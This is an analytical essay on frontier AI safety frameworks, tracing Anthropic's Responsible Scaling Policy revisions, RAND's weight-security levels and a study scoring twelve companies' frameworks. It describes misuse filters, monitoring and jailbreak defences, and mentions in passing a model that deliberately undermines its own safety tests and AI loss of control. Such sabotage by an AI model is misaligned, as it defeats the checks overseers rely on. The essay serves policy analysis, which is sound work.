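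Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that novelty strengthens the case for a limit. Their essay, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI development to walking through a minefield, where a sensible person avoids the mines a detector finds and also allows for the ones it misses. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding is no reason to treat a risk as small. They want companies to estimate the total risk, including from unknown dangers, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits.

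This would prevent a company from ignoring a danger just because it isn't on a list. But the company would also have to put a number on the dangers that nobody has imagined. Collman and colleagues say that even a guess is better than no number, since others can criticize it. That is a good reason to publish the guess, but a weaker reason to let a model's release depend on it, because two honest assessors might differ by a factor of a thousand and the company would prefer the lower figure.

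Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when there had been too few serious accidents to calculate a rate. They estimated the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI researchers can also break a disaster into steps, but AI models don't have parts with known failure rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists unsolved problems for each stage of the risk-management process, so specialists who favor the process don't regard it as ready to apply in full.

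A risk limit can therefore be set in advance, even though AI is too new for a complete list of safeguards for future abilities. But that newness also makes it hard to tell whether a company has stayed within the limit, which is a serious weakness if the company estimates its own risk.

Some individual safeguards also make sense despite the objection. Protecting a model's weights from thieves is useful whether the model is good at biology, hacking or something unexpected, and it takes long enough that a company should start early. A filter that blocks questions about one group of viruses is much riskier to specify years ahead. A regulator can also require developers to prove their case to outsiders without deciding now which tests will be convincing in five years.

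### Irreversible harm and the cost of a wrong list

Other industries improved many of their rules after accidents. An AI accident that killed a very large number of people or permanently removed human control might leave no chance to improve the rules afterward. On this view, AI's newness is a reason to prepare more.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) makes a version of this argument about emergencies. Countries built their systems for handling nuclear accidents and epidemics through decades of practice. But with AI, more severe harm and less time to respond could make learning by doing "undesirable or infeasible". Mengesha concludes that governments and companies must learn to work together before the first crisis.

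The argument shows that preparation is valuable, but it doesn't make anyone better at predicting what to prepare for. A company that spends its safety budget on the wrong protections has less left for the right ones, and may believe it is safer than it is. If the law lists the required safeguards, engineers may have to maintain an obsolete one after they have found a better one. These mistakes matter more when the possible harm is more severe, so severity alone can't justify a detailed list.

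Mengesha is also wary of plans that depend on one forecast, and recommends testing each plan against hundreds of possible futures to find where it fails. Under Mengesha's proposal, companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would record in advance how they would respond to a range of emergencies, what would trigger each response and what resources they would commit. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and drills and real incidents would help improve them. The proposal specifies responses to failure in advance, which is different from specifying a risk limit or a list of preventive safeguards.

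Under Campos and colleagues' rule, development must stop when no prepared safeguard can handle a danger. The advantage over a list of safeguards is that developers don't have to know which protection will eventually work. They only need to know that they don't have it yet. But the rule depends on a reliable trigger. Mengesha warns that a trigger that is too insensitive lets harm build up unnoticed, while repeated false alarms damage the trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax the standard.

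## What happened when AI companies wrote safeguards in advance

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework and has revised it eight times since 2023, recording each time what it changed and why. No other company has spent as long writing safeguards for models it hadn't built yet. But this is one company's history, and most of the people who have explained it in detail work there.

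### From listed measures to required results

During the first year, Anthropic fell short of several detailed rules in version 1.0 of the RSP. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It replaced the sample tasks for testing a model's autonomy with ones it thought were better, but did not amend the policy, although the policy's wording may have required an amendment. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the promised sixfold safety margin, because its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track its compliance.

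Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic extended the testing interval to six months, dropped the sixfold margin, and made the ASL-3 requirements, in its words, "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". It also stopped naming its tests in advance. Instead, it would have to make a case that each model was far enough from the capability thresholds.

In 2023, Anthropic chose a level of early signs of self-replication that would require ASL-3 safeguards. It later decided that this level did not call for those safeguards and made it a trigger for more testing instead. Critics of advance lists predict this kind of mistake, although Anthropic itself both set the original threshold and judged that it needed correcting.

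Anthropic kept planning specific safeguards, and in October 2024 it also published a non-binding description of those it was building for ASL-3. The protections against misuse had four layers: controls on who could use the model and how, filters that scan questions and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse). The security plans were more detailed and included planting fake model weights to catch intruders.

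Anthropic activated ASL-3 seven months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still describes protections that include filters, access controls and continuing work to find jailbreaks, so the plan was broadly right. But Anthropic was already building these safeguards by October 2024, and describing safeguards that are already being built is much easier than predicting what a model several generations away will need.

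Anthropic had more trouble with the later AI Safety Levels. In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, it dropped its promise to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one. It explained that dangerous abilities don't arrive in groups that match the levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

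In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from its scope. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but when a company relaxes a standard just as it takes effect, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has corrected a mistake or avoided a burden.

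### What the ASL-3 requirements achieved

Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that a model was dangerous. Its models were passing most of its quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, since a person who gets good answers about a pathogen may still fail to make one. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

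The safeguards were easier to put into practice than the threshold that was supposed to trigger them. Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but often could not tell for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold. It had hoped that crossing one would also help persuade governments and other companies to act, but uncertain results were not very persuasive.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP for version 3.0, thinks the advance requirements helped most in defending against jailbreaks. Anthropic's researchers prioritized better filters largely because of pressure from the RSP. The company then had to run the filters in its products, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and get partners to apply the same rules. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment helped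 settle which work came first. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something like the RSP, though he is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort.

Karnofsky thinks the requirements had a mixed effect on security. They led Anthropic to expand its security work and to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy files as large as a model's weights. But he worries that the focus on weights distracted from more ordinary improvements that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

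Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and later pushed for the change to version 3.0, so he has reasons to defend both the original idea and its replacement. His account is most convincing where it is unflattering to Anthropic, as in its description of what happened next.

### Pressure on the risk assessments

The old policy left ASL-4 and ASL-5 mostly undefined, but people generally understood that these levels would require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development or slowing it drastically.

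This gave Anthropic a reason to avoid concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure himself.

Anthropic's announcements show how much was left to judgment. On February 10, 2026, the company determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Koessler and colleagues had warned that a strict risk limit would tempt companies to produce low risk estimates, and a capability threshold can create the same temptation.

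### Two reasons for abandoning the lists

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which has no lists of required safeguards for future AI Safety Levels. Anthropic now uses the levels only to describe protections already in place. In Appendix B of version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still current in November, Anthropic explains that it found "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid" for future abilities. It prefers an approach close to requiring a safety case, in which it specifies what kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which attackers or other threats the argument must cover.

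Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 also turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures and it needs to catch up.

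Anthropic says it replaced the lists with arguments because nobody can yet say in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. It says it withdrew the commitment because a company that stops while others continue may fall behind, leaving the least careful developers to set the pace.

Only the first reason supports the objection that AI is too new for a safeguard catalog. Anthropic could have given up the lists and still promised not to release a dangerous model until it had a strong argument that the model was safe. It didn't make that promise because of competition, which would be a problem even if everyone knew which safeguards would work. An aircraft manufacturer facing an expensive certification rule at least knows that its competitors face it too.

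People close to the change disagree about which reason mattered more. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund call the competition problem Anthropic's main justification. Karnofsky says the rewrite was mainly about learning from design flaws. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, has said it was extremely hard to choose sensible, precise thresholds years ahead.

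### A list that exists but that nobody can follow yet

RAND, an American research institute, has already written something like a safeguard catalog for one kind of protection, the security of model weights. It defines five levels, SL1 to SL5, by how capable an attacker the developer must be able to stop, and attaches security measures to them. SL4 would protect against theft by state-level attackers. SL5 is for attacks by the world's most capable hacking organizations when stealing the model is a top priority for them.

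RAND says that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic cites SL5 as an example of a safeguard that a single company may be unable to achieve.

RAND's scale shows that at least some AI safeguards can be cataloged in advance, even though AI is new. Spies were stealing computer files long before anyone trained a large AI model, so security experts know a good deal about how an attack might happen and what would make it harder, and they can describe protections before they can build them. That experience doesn't help much with a danger such as a model that deliberately undermines its own safety tests, because there is no comparable history of attacks and defenses.

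Anthropic still uses RAND's scale in version 3.4, which recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace rare experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic therefore still names some safeguards in advance, but as a rough guide to what a strong argument would probably need.

### Whether the change was justified

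Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy but came to view it more favorably. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting that came with them. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models that only its employees can use. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals.

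Williams and Freund think a company should be honest about its constraints instead of retaining promises it won't keep. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. By version 2.0, the old policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, but that it still largely reports on and grades itself.

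The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was much more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He objected that Anthropic had benefited from people believing the promise, and quoted Oliver Habryka, who recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees said that the RSP bound the company. Thomas accepted that the company and many of its employees, including himself, had made the commitments sound firmer than they should have. Mowshowitz did agree that it was better to announce the change early than to break the commitment quietly later, and he did not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it had said it would.

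Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about the role of public anger when a company weakens its safety commitments. Karnofsky thinks that if people treat every such change as a betrayal, companies will be afraid to admit mistakes and fix bad policies. Mowshowitz replies that this anger was the enforcement mechanism. No regulator could punish Anthropic for breaking the RSP, so the promise was only as strong as the reputational damage from breaking it. Both points are plausible, and together they suggest that a voluntary policy is poorly suited to rules meant to be both strict and easy to correct.

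Chris Painter of METR, the AI testing group formerly called ARC Evals, warned that without a clear line that triggers a halt, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm.

### The new policy in late 2026

Anthropic reached one of its remaining thresholds within nine months. It considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as it would have been without AI's help. The second condition applies only if automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

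In an August report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

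Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be candid about risk once a finding no longer forced it to stop. The November announcement fits that prediction. But it had milder consequences for the company than a similar announcement would have had under the old policy, and the public can't see all the forecasts behind it.

Anthropic had planned several measures for this threshold, including keeping records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats, checking its models for dangerous tendencies, and getting better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met a version of the last goal, covering biological and chemical weapons, on October 6, almost three months before its target date, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A safeguard goal can evidently be specific, public and useful without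 being binding. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and judged for itself whether it had succeeded.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed a new model by six weeks and limited employees' use of it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found its misuse filters below the standard it thought more capable models needed. Amodei said the delay could continue if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic can therefore hold back a model without a detailed list of conditions for doing so, but the length of the delay depends on its own judgment of what is good enough.

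In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing it through legislation. CyberScoop reports that he favored blocking the training and release of new models until developers have matching safeguards, and having a federal body decide when a pause is necessary. His proposal resembles the commitment Anthropic gave up in February, except that it would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

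### Scores for twelve companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first RSP, and other companies followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 of these frameworks. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and supports each score with quotations.

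Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have improved considerably by copying one another.

The median score for risk treatment, which covers safeguards and how companies monitor them, was 21%. Companies tended to promise to develop protections without specifying them. For loss of control of an AI system, they mostly described open research questions. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The difficulty of foreseeing safeguards can't explain that result, since a risk limit doesn't depend on safeguards.

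Stelling and colleagues accept that vague promises may be practical when the technology is uncertain, but point out that such promises leave outsiders little to assess before a danger appears. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why, which makes it hard to tell a sensible update from a retreat. Because Anthropic published its changes, people can at least debate whether they were sensible.

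The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They also depend on the assumption that the other industries' methods are the right standard. The criteria come from the framework by Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, and one of its principles is that companies should specify safeguards in advance. Campos and Papadatos also worked on the scoring study. A company could therefore lose marks for moving from fixed lists toward case-by-case assessment, even though the World Health Organization made a similar move for laboratories in 2020.
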